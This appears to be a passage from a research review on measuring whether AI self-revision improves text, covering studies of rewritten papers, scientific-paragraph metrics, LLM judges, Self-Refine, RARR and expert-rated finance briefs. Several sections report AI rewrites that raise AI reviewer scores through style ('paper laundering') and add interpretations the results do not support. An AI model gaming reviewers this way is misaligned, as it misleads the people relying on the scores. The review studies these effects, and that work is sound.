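In another experiment, which works as a control for style, Li and colleagues had a model polish human-written papers paragraph by paragraph, changing the phrasing but keeping the content. With 40% of the text polished, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. This gain of 0.25 is about 70% of the 0.36 that human-written papers gained when the model also responded to criticisms. Luck may have contributed here too, since these papers started below the overall average. But scores kept rising as the share of polished text increased, which luck alone would not produce.

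Larger experiments confirm that rewording can raise scores. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 60 randomly chosen ICLR papers once, using the paper's AI review but no new experiments. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model. Selection for low scores can't explain the increase, because the papers were chosen at random.

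Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" and argue that the science did not improve. They found that the rewrites mostly changed the style, adding hedges such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust", and that the more substantial additions were mostly interpretations the results did not support. This is good evidence that the findings stayed the same, but it doesn't rule out that the papers became easier to read.

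The effect of confident wording on a paper's score also depends on which model reviews it. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared 504 papers with versions rewritten to sound more or less confident. The more confident versions scored higher than the originals with GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3, lower with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and about the same with two other models. All six models scored the less confident versions lower than the originals.

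Human readers may not prefer the papers that an AI reviewer scores higher. Li and colleagues paired human-written and machine-written papers on the same keywords, then took the 15 pairs in which the review agent had most strongly favoured the machine-written paper. In these pairs, the machine-written papers scored 6.5 on average and the human-written ones 5.68. Two people judged each pair without being told who had written which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of judgments and the machine-written one in 33.3%, and called the rest ties.

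These percentages correspond to 17 and 10 of 30 judgments. If readers had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't establish that people prefer the human papers. It suggests that they don't share the review agent's strong preference for the other papers, even though the researchers had removed the figures and appendices from the human papers to disguise them. But the pairs they judged were the most extreme of 100, so the result may not hold for the rest.

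### Revisions that add experiments

A reviewing loop can also address the kind of criticism that Li and colleagues set aside. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *AppliedScientist*, built a system that revises a paper's code, runs new experiments and updates the text. They tested it over five rounds on 30 ICLR papers, 25 of which had been rejected. In each round, their AI reviewer saw only the current version, without earlier comments or scores.

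Vats and colleagues count as resolved 128 of 150 criticisms of the execution, including missing baselines and weak evidence, but only 2 of 18 criticisms of the idea itself. The second result is unsurprising because the system had instructions to keep the paper's central contribution.

The reviewer that guided the revisions gave the originals an average score of 5.37 and the best version of each paper an average of 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. Scores from an outside AI reviewer rose by 0.65. Picking the best of several versions raises both figures, and would add about 0.47 points by chance alone if a reviewer's scores for the same paper had a standard deviation of 0.4.

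Papers that the system revised without a reviewer's comments, using the same general prompt in every round, improved much less. The system could run experiments in both conditions, which suggests that the comments helped. But the outside reviewer did not score the self-revised papers. Their only scores came from the reviewer whose comments had guided the other papers, so part of the difference could come from those other papers fitting that reviewer's preferences.

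### Human readers compare the versions

*APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that rewriting can improve a paper in readers' judgment. Its system first searched for a review rubric whose scores predicted how often a paper would be cited. A model then repeatedly revised each paper's text to raise its score on that rubric, leaving the tables unchanged. Three people who had relevant PhDs or were working towards them compared each original with its revision, without knowing which was which.

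| Readers who preferred the revision | Pairs of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 174 | 47.8% |
| 2 of 3 | 113 | 31.0% |
| 1 of 3 | 65 | 17.9% |
| 0 of 3 | 12 | 3.3% |

At least two of the three readers preferred the revision in 287 of 364 pairs (79%) and the original in the other 77. The revision received 74% of individual votes. All three readers agreed on 51% of the pairs, compared with about 25% if they had been guessing, so many of the differences were visible. The results include no ties, so the share of pairs with a visible difference can't be calculated.

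This finding is evidence that not every gain from rewording comes from exploiting the metric. But it doesn't validate the gains in the other experiments, because Zhao and colleagues used a purpose-built rubric and up to 120 rounds of search. Readers who prefer a clearer paper may also miss a subtle change to a technical claim, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't guarantee the revisions are free of such changes.

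Annotators checking for one specific flaw can catch such damage if they look for it. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied machine-written research proposals that claimed credit for something an earlier paper had already done. Five people judged 1,080 pairs of originals and revisions without knowing which of three methods had produced each revision. A repair counted as successful only if it fixed the false claim, added no new one and kept the useful content.

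Among the 240 proposals that needed correction, the model repaired 11.7% when told which claim to examine but not given the earlier paper. With the paper, it repaired 39.1%. With the third method, which also made it check each claim against the paper before editing, it repaired 72.2%. But giving the model the paper without this check also led to more new errors. Across all 360 proposals, the annotators found new errors in 16 revisions made without the paper, 29 made with it and none made with the added check.

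Du and colleagues also tested an automatic measure of exaggerated novelty, using 175 pairs of proposals written with and without access to the earlier paper. For each pair, they checked whether a drop in the measure matched human judgments of whether the proposal had toned down its main claim. The two agreed in only 52% of pairs. Part of the disagreement arises because the measure covered every claim in a proposal, while the annotators followed just one. Human judgments also varied for 88 of the 360 originals, where annotations collected with two of the methods differed on whether the same text needed correction.

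## Scientific paragraphs and metrics that favour leaving text unchanged

A score can also fall when a text gets better. This happens with metrics that compare a revision with a human one, because a model can improve a paragraph in ways its author didn't think of. In one study of scientific writing, a paragraph returned unchanged scored higher on most of the usual metrics than the revisions of all six models tested.

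### Six models revise the same paragraphs

Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Reliable Evaluation Metrics for Scientific Text Revision*, used 258 paragraphs from research papers. Each came with the author's own later revision and two instructions describing how to get there from the earlier version. Five general-purpose models and CoEdIT-XL, a model trained specifically to edit text, revised every paragraph under both instructions. People wrote the original paragraphs, so this isn't strictly self-revision, but the scoring problem is the same.

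The paragraphs came from *ParaRev* (Jourdan, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025), an earlier dataset by largely the same team. The team started with 1.89 million pairs of differing paragraphs and kept the 48,203 with substantial changes. They wrote instructions only where the author had added no new information, since a model could not be expected to guess it. Every paragraph in the test had therefore been reworked by its author, and returning one unchanged would not follow the instruction.

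The metrics all use the author's revision as the reference, but they compare it with the output in different ways.

- BLEU counts shared sequences of one to four words.
- ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.
- BERTScore represents each word in its context as a list of numbers and measures how closely the words of the two texts match, so a synonym can earn partial credit.
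- GLEU adapts BLEU to correction tasks. As *A Formal Framework for Fluency-based Multi-Reference Evaluation in Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) explains, it also uses the original text, and it takes off points for errors left uncorrected.
- SARI compares the output with both the original and the reference, and averages separate scores for the words added, kept and deleted.

For the human inspection, three professors and seven PhD students compared 1,548 pairs of revisions, with the two revisions in each pair written by different models. They judged whether each revision followed the instruction and whether they would accept it if the paper were theirs. They also judged which of the two they would rather include. A revision counted as favoured if the annotator preferred it, or preferred neither but found that only that one was acceptable or followed the instruction.

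| Version | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SARI | GLEU | Favoured by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 66.00 | 78.30 | 95.95 | 60.63 | 25.78 | Not compared |
| GPT-4o | 49.34 | 68.20 | 94.45 | 43.54 | 31.35 | 58.33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 46.78 | 65.61 | 93.90 | 42.74 | 30.31 | 53.68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 51.68 | 69.54 | 94.80 | 45.06 | 32.67 | 52.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.66 | 62.07 | 93.53 | 39.33 | 25.78 | 46.12% |
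| Mistral 7B | 27.77 | 50.79 | 92.14 | 31.63 | 15.38 | 42.83% |
| CoEdIT-XL | 50.24 | 67.46 | 93.90 | 39.60 | 23.84 | 3.29% |

The unchanged text scored higher than every model's revisions on all the metrics except GLEU. GPT-4o's revisions lowered the BLEU score by 16.66 points, although people preferred them in 58.33% of comparisons with other models. CoEdIT-XL had the second-highest BLEU score among the models but came last in the human comparisons by a wide margin. It mostly corrected grammar and typing errors, and sometimes deleted large parts of a paragraph.

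Nobody in the study compared a revision with the original paragraph, so we don't know how often revision helped, what the discernible share was or how large the net improvement was. The evidence against leaving the text unchanged is indirect. An unchanged copy would have failed the question about following the instruction, and people rarely favoured the model that made the most cautious edits.

### Why editing loses points

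Jourdan and colleagues traced the problem to *edit distance*, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Most of the metrics correlated strongly with it, so revisions that changed more of the original scored lower. The correlation was weaker for SARI and GLEU, at 0.52 or less. Even so, all five metrics in the table rank the five general-purpose models exactly by how little they changed the text, from GPT-4o mini (175 characters on average) to Mistral 7B (343).

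That pattern alone doesn't discredit the metrics, because people also ranked the two heaviest editors lowest of those five. The unchanged copy's high score is harder to defend. An author usually leaves much of a paragraph alone, so a copy shares all of that text with the reference. A model loses overlap when it edits a passage the author kept, and when it edits a passage the author changed, it gains overlap only if it chooses some of the same words.

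An invented example shows how a good rewrite loses. Suppose the instruction is to make this sentence more concise:

- Original: "The results that we obtained show that the method is able to work well on small datasets."
- Author's revision: "The results we obtained show that the method works well on small datasets."
- Model's revision: "Our results show that the method performs well with little data."

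Most readers would probably find the model's sentence at least as good as the author's revision. The original has 17 words and shares 12 of them, in order, with the 13-word revision. ROUGE-L divides twice the number of shared words by the total length of both texts, so the original scores 24/30, or 0.80. The model's sentence has 11 words and shares only six with the revision, so it scores 12/24, or 0.50.

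SARI was designed to avoid this, but whether it succeeds here depends on how the software scores zero divided by zero. A copy adds nothing, so it scores 0 for additions. It scores about 0.83 for keeping words, since it keeps everything the author kept plus a few words the author cut. Its deletion score is the share of its deleted words that the author also deleted, which is zero divided by zero because a copy deletes nothing. According to Hugging Face's *Metric Card for SARI*, the documentation for a widely used version of the metric, that version counts zero divided by zero as 1, whereas the original code counted it as 0. The example's scores, counting single words only, are as follows.

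| Version | ROUGE-L | SARI, 0/0 = 0 | SARI, 0/0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copy | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Model's revision | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The choice of convention reverses the result, and it appears to have done so in published research. Gruzinov, Sycheva and colleagues (2025) point out in *Excision Score* that a copy can score at most about a third under the original convention. The copy's 60.63 in the scientific paragraphs is possible only if it received credit for deletions it never made. Without that credit it would have scored about 27, below all six models. Du and colleagues, whose linguists compared documents before and after human revision, also trained models to revise such documents and scored an unchanged copy. The copy beat all twelve trained models on BLEU and ROUGE-L but came second to last on SARI, with 29.47. BLEU and ROUGE-L therefore do favour copying, but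 SARI's apparent preference for it is probably an artefact of the software.

Gruzinov and colleagues propose removing the text that the original, the reference and the output all share, then applying SARI to what remains. An unchanged copy then scores zero. They tested this on nearly 27,000 attempts to fix bugs in short programs, where running the program shows whether the fix worked. Their score correlated with success at 0.64, compared with 0.57 for SARI and about 0.51 for BLEU. When they added a long block of identical text to the start of every version, BLEU's correlation fell to about 0.45 and theirs did not change. On a second set of programs that needed larger edits, the metrics did about equally well.

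Removing shared text solves only half the problem, because the author's revision is still only one of many good ones. For *Towards Automated Document Revision* (Mita, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2024), three professional editors independently revised the openings of 64 research papers. When two editors changed the same passage, they agreed on the type of edit 83% of the time, but the passages they chose to change overlapped only 32% of the time. One editor's version would therefore be a poor reference for scoring even another editor's work.

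Correcting grammar leaves less freedom than rewriting a paragraph, but even there the reference is often not the best answer. In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,730 corrections by a specially trained GPT-4o that differed from the reference. Two LLM judges decided the cases on which they agreed, and people decided the remaining third. The model's version was rated better than the reference in 36% of cases, equally good in 38% and worse in 26%. *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) reports that reference-based metrics often agree less with people when the corrections include rewrites for fluency. In translation, too, scores from metrics that match strings of words can fall as a model keeps refining its output, while neural metrics trained on human ratings depend less on exact wording.

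### What matched people's choices better

For each of the 1,548 pairs, Jourdan and colleagues checked whether an automatic method gave the same verdict as the annotator, which could be revision A, revision B or a tie. Random guessing would be right a third of the time, and always choosing A would be right 44% of the time. ROUGE-L was right in 41% of pairs, BERTScore in 45%, SARI in 47% and GLEU in 50%. LLM judges that chose between the two revisions did best, averaging 56%. ParaPLUIE, a metric that uses a small language model to judge whether two texts mean the same and needs no reference, was right in 55%.

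The judges' advantage came from recognising whether a revision had followed the instruction. In the 530 pairs where only one revision had done so, they matched people 82% of the time. They were weaker on correctness, which here means whether the annotator would accept the revision in their own paper. In the 214 pairs where both revisions followed the instruction but only one was acceptable, the reference-based metrics picked the acceptable one more often than the judges did. The author's version evidently contains information about what an acceptable revision looks like, even if it is a poor template, but showing it to the judges barely changed their accuracy. In the 575 pairs where both revisions were acceptable and the annotator preferred one, no method did well.

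Jourdan and colleagues therefore recommend combining a small LLM judge to check that the instruction was followed, ParaPLUIE to check that the meaning has survived, and SARI and GLEU to help separate close candidates. This is sensible given where each method succeeded, but they report no results for the combination.

LLM judges may also have the opposite bias to BLEU.

| Revising model | Average edit distance from original | Favoured by people | Favoured by LLM judges |
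|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 343 | 43% | 65% |
| Llama 3 8B | 270 | 46% | 59% |
| Llama 3 70B | 235 | 54% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 197 | 58% | 51% |
| CoEdIT-XL | 191 | 3% | 6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 175 | 52% | 51% |

Apart from CoEdIT-XL, the LLM judges tended to favour the models that changed the most, while people tended to favour those that changed less. Six models are too few to establish the cause, and the judges may have favoured Mistral's revisions for another reason. But replacing BLEU with an LLM judge could mean overrating thorough revisions instead of underrating them. Mistral 7B was also biased as a judge, choosing the revision labelled A in 82% of pairs. The judges declared ties in at most 6% of pairs, compared with 15% for people, so a judge would overstate the share of pairs with a discernible difference.

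Other studies have found similar strengths and weaknesses in automatic metrics. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports that when LLM judges assess code edits, they focus on whether the requested change was made correctly and with few other alterations, while people give more weight to clearer code. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 LLM-based metrics of peer review content on 4,044 rewrites that kept the meaning, and many of the scores changed with the wording.

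Judges can also struggle when a change is small. Mita and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of paragraphs that differed by one professional edit and asked which was the revised version. With a basic prompt, it was right 42% to 59% of the time, depending on the type of edit, compared with 50% for guessing. A much smaller model trained on examples of such edits reached 79% to 90%. When the researchers damaged the original paragraphs, the trained model preferred the undamaged version 96% of the time, which suggests it had learned more than the editors' favourite phrases.

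### How far people agree

All these comparisons treat a human verdict as the truth, but people often disagree about revisions. Researchers usually report agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the matches that two annotators would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Jourdan and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of only 0.33 on which revision they would rather include, and 0.55 on whether a revision was acceptable. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Both figures come from the 129 pairs that two people judged; every other pair had one annotator. GPT-4o's 58.33% is an average over 516 comparisons, so it is fairly stable, but another annotator might well have reached a different verdict on any one paragraph.

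This disagreement also limits what a metric can achieve. The LLM judges' average kappa with people was 0.25, but the kappa between two people was itself only 0.33. The comparison is rough because the 0.25 also includes the answers about acceptability and instructions.

In *What Can We Learn from Noun Substitutions in Revision Histories?*, Anthonio and Roth (2020) collected sentences in which an editor had replaced one or more nouns. The sentences came from wikiHow, a site of how-to guides that anyone can edit. Two graduate students compared 499 pairs blind and could call the two sentences equally good.

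| First annotator | Second: revision better | Second: equally good | Second: original better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision better | 153 | 65 | 7 |
| Equally good | 35 | 142 | 30 |
| Original better | 16 | 32 | 19 |

The annotators gave the same answer for 314 pairs, or 62.9%. The first chose "revision better" 45.1% of the time and the second 40.9%, so by chance both would choose it for 0.451 × 0.409, or 18.4%, of pairs. Adding the corresponding figures for the other two answers gives a chance agreement of 39.8%. Kappa is therefore (0.629 − 0.398) / (1 − 0.398), or 0.38.

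In 162 of the 185 pairs on which the annotators disagreed, one saw a difference in quality and the other didn't. They preferred opposite sentences in only 23 pairs. When both had a preference, they chose the same sentence 88% of the time, so this study's kappa doesn't mean that people can't tell good revisions from bad.

The abstract reports that a trained classifier identified the revised sentence with close to 70% accuracy, and that people did similarly well. The two annotators actually chose the revision in 45% and 41% of pairs, but they could declare a tie, while the classifier had to choose one sentence from each pair. If each tie counts as half a success, both annotators score about 65%. In the terms used for self-revision, the discernible share was 59% and 52%, and the net improvement was 32% and 30%.

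The annotators' judgments depended heavily on what the editor had changed. Of the 153 revisions that both annotators preferred, 88 corrected an error such as a misspelling or a wrong word form. Many of the others used a more specific noun. When the editor replaced "pictures" with "photos", the annotators usually judged the two versions equally good. The same may be true when a model smoothly rewords a scientific paragraph.

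Knowing who wrote a text can also create a preference. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants chose research abstracts that a model had edited 45% of the time, compared with 27% to 28% for abstracts written entirely by people or entirely by a model. But the preference came mainly from participants who had been told how each abstract was produced, 55% of whom chose the edited one. A blind comparison removes this influence, but readers may still disagree.

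### Metrics that need no reference

A metric that scores a text directly doesn't depend on a single reference, but its scores may still not reflect what readers notice. Du and colleagues tested four such metrics against their linguists' verdicts on human revisions, using the seven documents revised over three rounds and another 50 revised once. On those 50, the verdicts averaged +0.58, a clear improvement, but the fluency and coherence scores fell, as they had in the first round of the smaller set.

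None of the four measures had a statistically significant correlation with the verdicts. The coefficients ranged from −0.22 to 0.20, and some had the wrong sign. Fluency scores tended to fall when the linguists saw an improvement. On a standard readability formula, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs, the 50 revised documents were slightly easier to read on average. But the revisions that the linguists preferred gained no more in readability than the others, and if anything slightly less. The fourth measure, which estimates how much of the original's content survives in the revision, had a correlation of about 0.1.

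With about 70 revisions, only a correlation stronger than roughly 0.23 would be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. Noise in the verdicts makes this more likely. If the linguists' combined verdict correlated at 0.6 with the view of a much larger panel, a metric that correlated at 0.3 with that panel would show a correlation of only about 0.18 in a study like this.

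## Revisions that people preferred in blind comparisons

In the essay experiment, readers' ratings of GPT-3.5's last rewrites fell while the judge's scores stayed high. In several other studies, people who checked the results favoured the revisions. The best known of these studies also did the most to popularise self-revision.

### Self-Refine

In Self-Refine, a 2023 method, a single model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and uses the feedback to write a new one. It repeats the last two steps for a set number of rounds or until it meets some other stopping condition. The method needs no further training. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as an established form of test-time scaling, which means using more computation to produce an answer instead of for training.

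Self-Refine tested its revision method on seven tasks, including solving school mathematics problems, speeding up programs, replying in a dialogue, inventing acronyms and rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment. Some of these tasks have no answer key, so GPT-4 was asked which of two outputs it preferred. When GPT-4 had also written the dialogue replies, it chose the refined reply 74.6% of the time and the first attempt 25.4%, a gain of 49.2 percentage points. For replies written by two older models, the gains were 27.2 and 19.8 points.

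The developers then compared about 150 pairs of outputs per task themselves, without knowing which method had produced each output. They could also answer that either would do.

| Task | Refined better | First better | Either | Discernible share | Net improvement | GPT-4 agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing sentiment | 75.0% | 21.4% | 3.6% | 96.4% | 53.6% | 82% |
| Acronyms | 44.6% | 12.2% | 43.2% | 56.8% | 32.4% | 68% |
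| Dialogue replies | 47.6% | 19.7% | 32.8% | 67.2% | 27.9% | 71% |

The discernible share may be slightly too low, because some ties could be pairs in which the loop stopped without changing anything.

People preferred the refined output on all three tasks, and the net improvement for dialogue falls within the range of gains that GPT-4 reported. Ties explain most of the difference between the sentiment and acronym results. When people had a preference, they chose the refined version 78% of the time for sentiment and 79% for acronyms, but they had no preference in over 40% of the acronym pairs.

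GPT-4's agreement with people is harder to interpret. If ties are left out, a trivial judge that always chose the refined version would match 78%, 79% and 71% of the human verdicts on the three tasks. GPT-4 did slightly better than this judge on sentiment, worse on acronyms and no better on dialogue. If ties count, the trivial judge matches only 75%, 45% and 48%, and GPT-4 looks much better by comparison. High agreement on a set where most revisions are good doesn't show that a judge could pick out the bad ones.

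The developers also checked whether refinement helped only because it gave the model more tries. They had a model produce four separate first attempts, and people still preferred the refined output to all four. This is stronger evidence that revision caused the improvement than most studies of self-revision provide, though the judges had an interest in the result.

### What a tie can mean

A tie can mean that readers saw no difference between two outputs, or that they saw one but had no preference. Two acronyms for the same title, for example, may share no letters, yet a reader may be equally happy with either. The two kinds of tie are equivalent for someone deciding whether revision is worthwhile, but someone trying to improve the method needs to tell them apart, because the first calls for bolder edits and the second for better ones.

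A forced choice doesn't record ties. If readers had been forced to choose and had split the tied acronym pairs evenly, the refined versions would have won by 66% to 34%. Having two readers judge every pair makes it possible to estimate how many pairs were ties. If the readers always agree when they can see a difference and guess when they can't, they will disagree on half of the pairs with no visible difference. A disagreement rate of 20% would then imply that about 40% of pairs had no visible difference. This is an upper estimate, because real readers also disagree when their tastes differ.

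Another approach is to sort pairs by score difference and see where people stop noticing it. Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, did this with replies to pro-Russian propaganda about the war in Ukraine. Eighteen AI agents, each imitating a real pro-Russian account, scored every reply from 0 to 100 for persuasiveness, emotional engagement and likelihood of being shared. They also listed good and bad points, which another agent used to rewrite the prompt that generated the replies, for up to 25 rounds.

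In an initial check by Kronfeld and colleagues, human judgments matched the scores only for persuasiveness, and only when the score difference was large. After the team changed the prompts, people detected the large differences but could not tell apart replies with close scores. The professional writers who ranked edited paragraphs also agreed with the metric far more often when the scores were far apart. In both studies, a small score gain was a poor predictor of what a reader would notice.

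### Edits that have to match a source

Self-Refine gives the model no new information, whereas *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) lets a model look things up before it edits. It takes four steps to revise a passage that a language model has written.

1. A model writes questions that cover the claims in the passage.
2. A search engine finds web pages for each question, and a ranking model selects the most relevant extract.
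3. A model decides whether the extract and the passage imply different answers to the question.
4. If they do, the model edits the passage to agree with the extract, changing as little else as possible. The system rejects very large edits.

The finished passage comes with up to five extracts as evidence. People then judged it on two scores. *Attribution* is the share of sentences that at least one extract fully supports. *Preservation* measures how much of the original survives, and combines a human verdict with a count of changed characters:

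preservation = intent × max(1 − edit distance / length of the original, 0)

Intent is 1 if the annotator says the revision completely preserves the purpose of the original, and 0 otherwise. Annotators ignored differences in factual detail when they judged intent, because the system is meant to correct facts.

The second score, preservation, is necessary because attribution is easy to exploit. An editor could replace the passage with one of the retrieved web pages and get a perfect attribution score. Milder versions happen in practice. One passage named the judge who headed an Indian pay commission, then said that the commission began in 2014 and reported in 2016. EFEC, an earlier system for correcting facts, cut this to one sentence saying that the commission was created in 2014. Attribution rose from 50% to 100%, but preservation was zero. RARR changed 2016 to 2015, the correct year, and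 kept the rest.

Gao and colleagues tested three systems on 150 answers to factual questions, 150 chains of reasoning and 150 dialogue replies. The third system was the research step built into the dialogue model LaMDA.

| Passages | System | Attribution, judged by people | Gain, people | Gain, automatic | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 12.9 | 18.7 | 10.4 |
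| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 12.1 | 10.4 | 21.1 |
| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 83.1 |
| Reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 27.2 | 20.8 | 3.8 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 11.2 | 10.5 | 33.7 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 84.6 |
| Dialogue | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 35.5 | 28.3 | 23.7 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 11.1 | 19.8 | 12.0 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 15.1 | 10.6 | 78.1 |

EFEC scores highest on attribution for all three kinds of passage, but it discards most of what each passage was meant to say. Gao and colleagues combine attribution and preservation scores with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either score is low. RARR has the highest combined score on all three kinds, at 57.0, 45.9 and 41.5.

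An unchanged copy is a useful comparison here too, because copies scored well on metrics for scientific paragraphs. A copy would have a preservation score of 100 and keep its original attribution score, giving combined scores of 52.3, 39.4 and 23.3 for the passages that RARR edited. RARR beats copying by 5 to 18 points on this measure, though its gain is modest for factual answers. EFEC beats copying only on dialogue.

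The scores before and after editing both measure how well the evidence the system found supports the text, so finding good sources can't by itself explain the rise, and the edits must have contributed. Regression to the mean is not a concern because the passages weren't selected for low scores. But after a pilot with three annotators per passage, only one person rated each, and nobody asked readers which version they preferred. The results show only that people found more of the text supported after editing.

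The automatic attribution score comes from a model trained to judge whether one text implies another. It correlated with human verdicts at 0.74, and the automatic preservation score correlated with the human one at 0.62. Both correlations were calculated on scores for single texts, not on changes between versions. The attribution metric was also biased towards marking unsupported sentences as supported. For factual answers, the originals scored 45.6 on the metric and 35.4 with human raters.

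This bias largely cancels out in the score gain because the metric also overrated RARR's edited answers by about the same amount. The automatic gain was 9.3 points, compared with 8.0 from human ratings. Across the nine rows of the table, the automatic and human gains correlate at 0.83. This is one of the better results for a metric used to measure change, though it rests on only nine averages, and single passages would be noisier. The match is worst for LaMDA's dialogue replies, where the automatic gain was nearly twice the human one.

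A revision can improve a passage's attribution but make it less accurate. One original correctly said that a police drama had aired on NBC. RARR found a page advertising reruns on MeTV and changed the text to say that the series had aired there. In another case, it corrected the number of fingers on Homer Simpson's hand from five to four but kept the conclusion that one hand is enough to count to five. When Gao and colleagues had a model answer the original questions from the edited passages, accuracy rose by roughly 5% for factual questions. For the reasoning questions, it fell with all three systems, by up to 2.6%.

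RARR also had little effect where web searches found nothing relevant. On news summaries, which often concern obscure people and events, its automatic attribution score fell from 18.3 to 16.9.

### Finance professionals compare three versions

*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal, 2026) gives human criticism a larger role. It studies short business briefs that answer questions about public companies, such as how a firm's profit margin has changed. Finance professionals compared answers from three models, voted for the best and wrote comments. A model then revised the winning answer in two ways. *Critique-based* refinement used a digest of the comments. *Vote-based* refinement used only the answers and votes, so the model had to infer what a better answer would contain.

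To test the results, Ling and colleagues chose the 50 questions on which the first group had most clearly agreed about the best answer. They recruited 100 new professionals and showed each of them five questions, with the original and both revisions unlabelled and in random order. They rated every version from 1 to 10, picked a favourite and said how much more work it needed. This produced 500 evaluations, about ten per question.

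| | Original | Critique-based | Vote-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | 6.87 | 7.33 | 7.29 |
| Questions on which it had the highest mean | 18 | 22 | 10 |
| "No further improvement needed", among people who preferred it | 42% | 52% | 41% |

Both revisions scored significantly higher than the original, by 0.46 and 0.42 points. These gains are about 0.2 standard deviations of the original ratings, at the bottom of the range that health researchers consider just large enough to matter to patients. People who said a question was relevant to their own job saw a bigger improvement from critique-based refinement (0.53 points) than people who said it was not (0.29). This suggests that the revisions did more than make the briefs look professional.

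The second row is weaker evidence than it seems. A revision came first on 32 of the 50 questions, but two of the three versions were revisions, so one would come first on about 33 if all three were equally good. Studies that compare several revisions with one original need to allow for this. *FocusGen* (2026), which had AI agents criticise generated images over several rounds, used an adjusted random baseline. Participants chose from one initial image and up to four refined ones, so a random choice would be a refined image up to 80% of the time. They chose refined images more often than the adjusted baseline.

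The third row doesn't show that critique-based refinement more often produces work that needs no further revision. The association between the version people preferred and the amount of further work they wanted was not significant (p = 0.55), and each percentage comes from a different set of people and questions. The professionals also disagreed about which version was best. More than 70% of them agreed on only 7 of the 50 questions, and on 28 they were essentially split. Some of those splits may reflect different tastes, and others may reflect differences too small to matter. An "about the same" option, which the first survey included, would have helped distinguish these cases.

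Refinement helped weak answers most. Those with the lowest ratings gained up to 4 points, while those that had averaged 9 or 10 lost 2.2. The correlation between an answer's original rating and its gain was −0.90. Some of this is regression to the mean, but if refinement did nothing and the ratings of both versions varied equally, chance alone would produce a correlation no stronger than about −0.71. So the revisions probably did make quality more even. Ling and colleagues report that unnecessary restructuring made some strong answers less specific.

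They recommend refining only answers that fall below some threshold. RARR does something similar by editing only where it finds a disagreement with a source. It made no changes to 90% of the factual answers that were already almost fully supported.

No automatic metric scored the briefs, so the study can't show whether a score gain would have predicted the professionals' ratings. It is also limited evidence about accuracy, because participants judged whether a brief was useful and were not asked to check its figures. Ling and colleagues warn that the model may have introduced false statements, and that showing versions side by side may draw attention to tables and headings at the expense of content.

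### Conditions that may explain the successes

Specific feedback may explain why people preferred some revisions. When Self-Refine replaced detailed feedback with generic comments, ChatGPT's score for reversing sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2. For acronyms, though, a similar change lowered GPT-3.5's score only from 56.4 to 54.0. The business briefs are a more direct test because people rated both versions, and there the written critiques made no measurable difference (7.33 against 7.29, p = 0.70). The model may have been able to guess most of what the experts would say. Guessing even had an advantage in one case, where vote-based refinement cut a rambling answer from 1,643 words to 478, while the critique-based version kept much of the irrelevant material.

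Outside information seems to matter more for some tasks than for others. RARR could not have corrected the pay commission's date without a source, but a model rewriting a negative review as a positive one can use the text to check whether it has succeeded. Self-Refine helped with that kind of task but barely raised GPT-4's score on school mathematics, from 92.9% to 93.1%.

The automatic scores also measured nearly the same thing that people were asked to judge. GPT-4 and the human judges both chose between two outputs, and RARR's metric estimated whether a source supports a sentence, which its annotators also judged. In *FocusGen*, by contrast, the agents checked images for literal agreement with stated preferences, while people responded to composition, mood and coherence, which may explain why their rankings differed.

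Asking an automatic judge and human readers the same question does not guarantee that they will agree, however. The essay judge used the same rubric as the readers and still overrated the rewrites. One possible explanation is that it had taken part in the revision, whereas RARR's metric was not used to decide what to edit and GPT-4 compared Self-Refine's outputs in a separate prompt. The propaganda replies complicate this explanation, because the agents that scored them also guided the revision and remembered earlier rounds, yet people still recognised the largest improvements. Scores from agents involved in the revision can therefore be useful when the difference is big enough.

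## Web pages rebuilt from screenshots

In screenshot-to-code tasks, a model gets a picture of a web page and writes HTML and CSS (the code for a page's content and appearance) to reproduce it. A browser then *renders*, or draws, the page from that code. To revise, the model compares a picture of its page with the target and changes the code to bring them closer. People can check the result by comparing the first and revised pages with the target, so the task has a much clearer standard than an essay does.

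The most direct count of visible improvements comes from a closely related task, redrawing charts from pictures. *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined every test chart whose score rose on the second attempt and found an easily visible improvement in 76.5% of them. The evidence for web pages is less direct.
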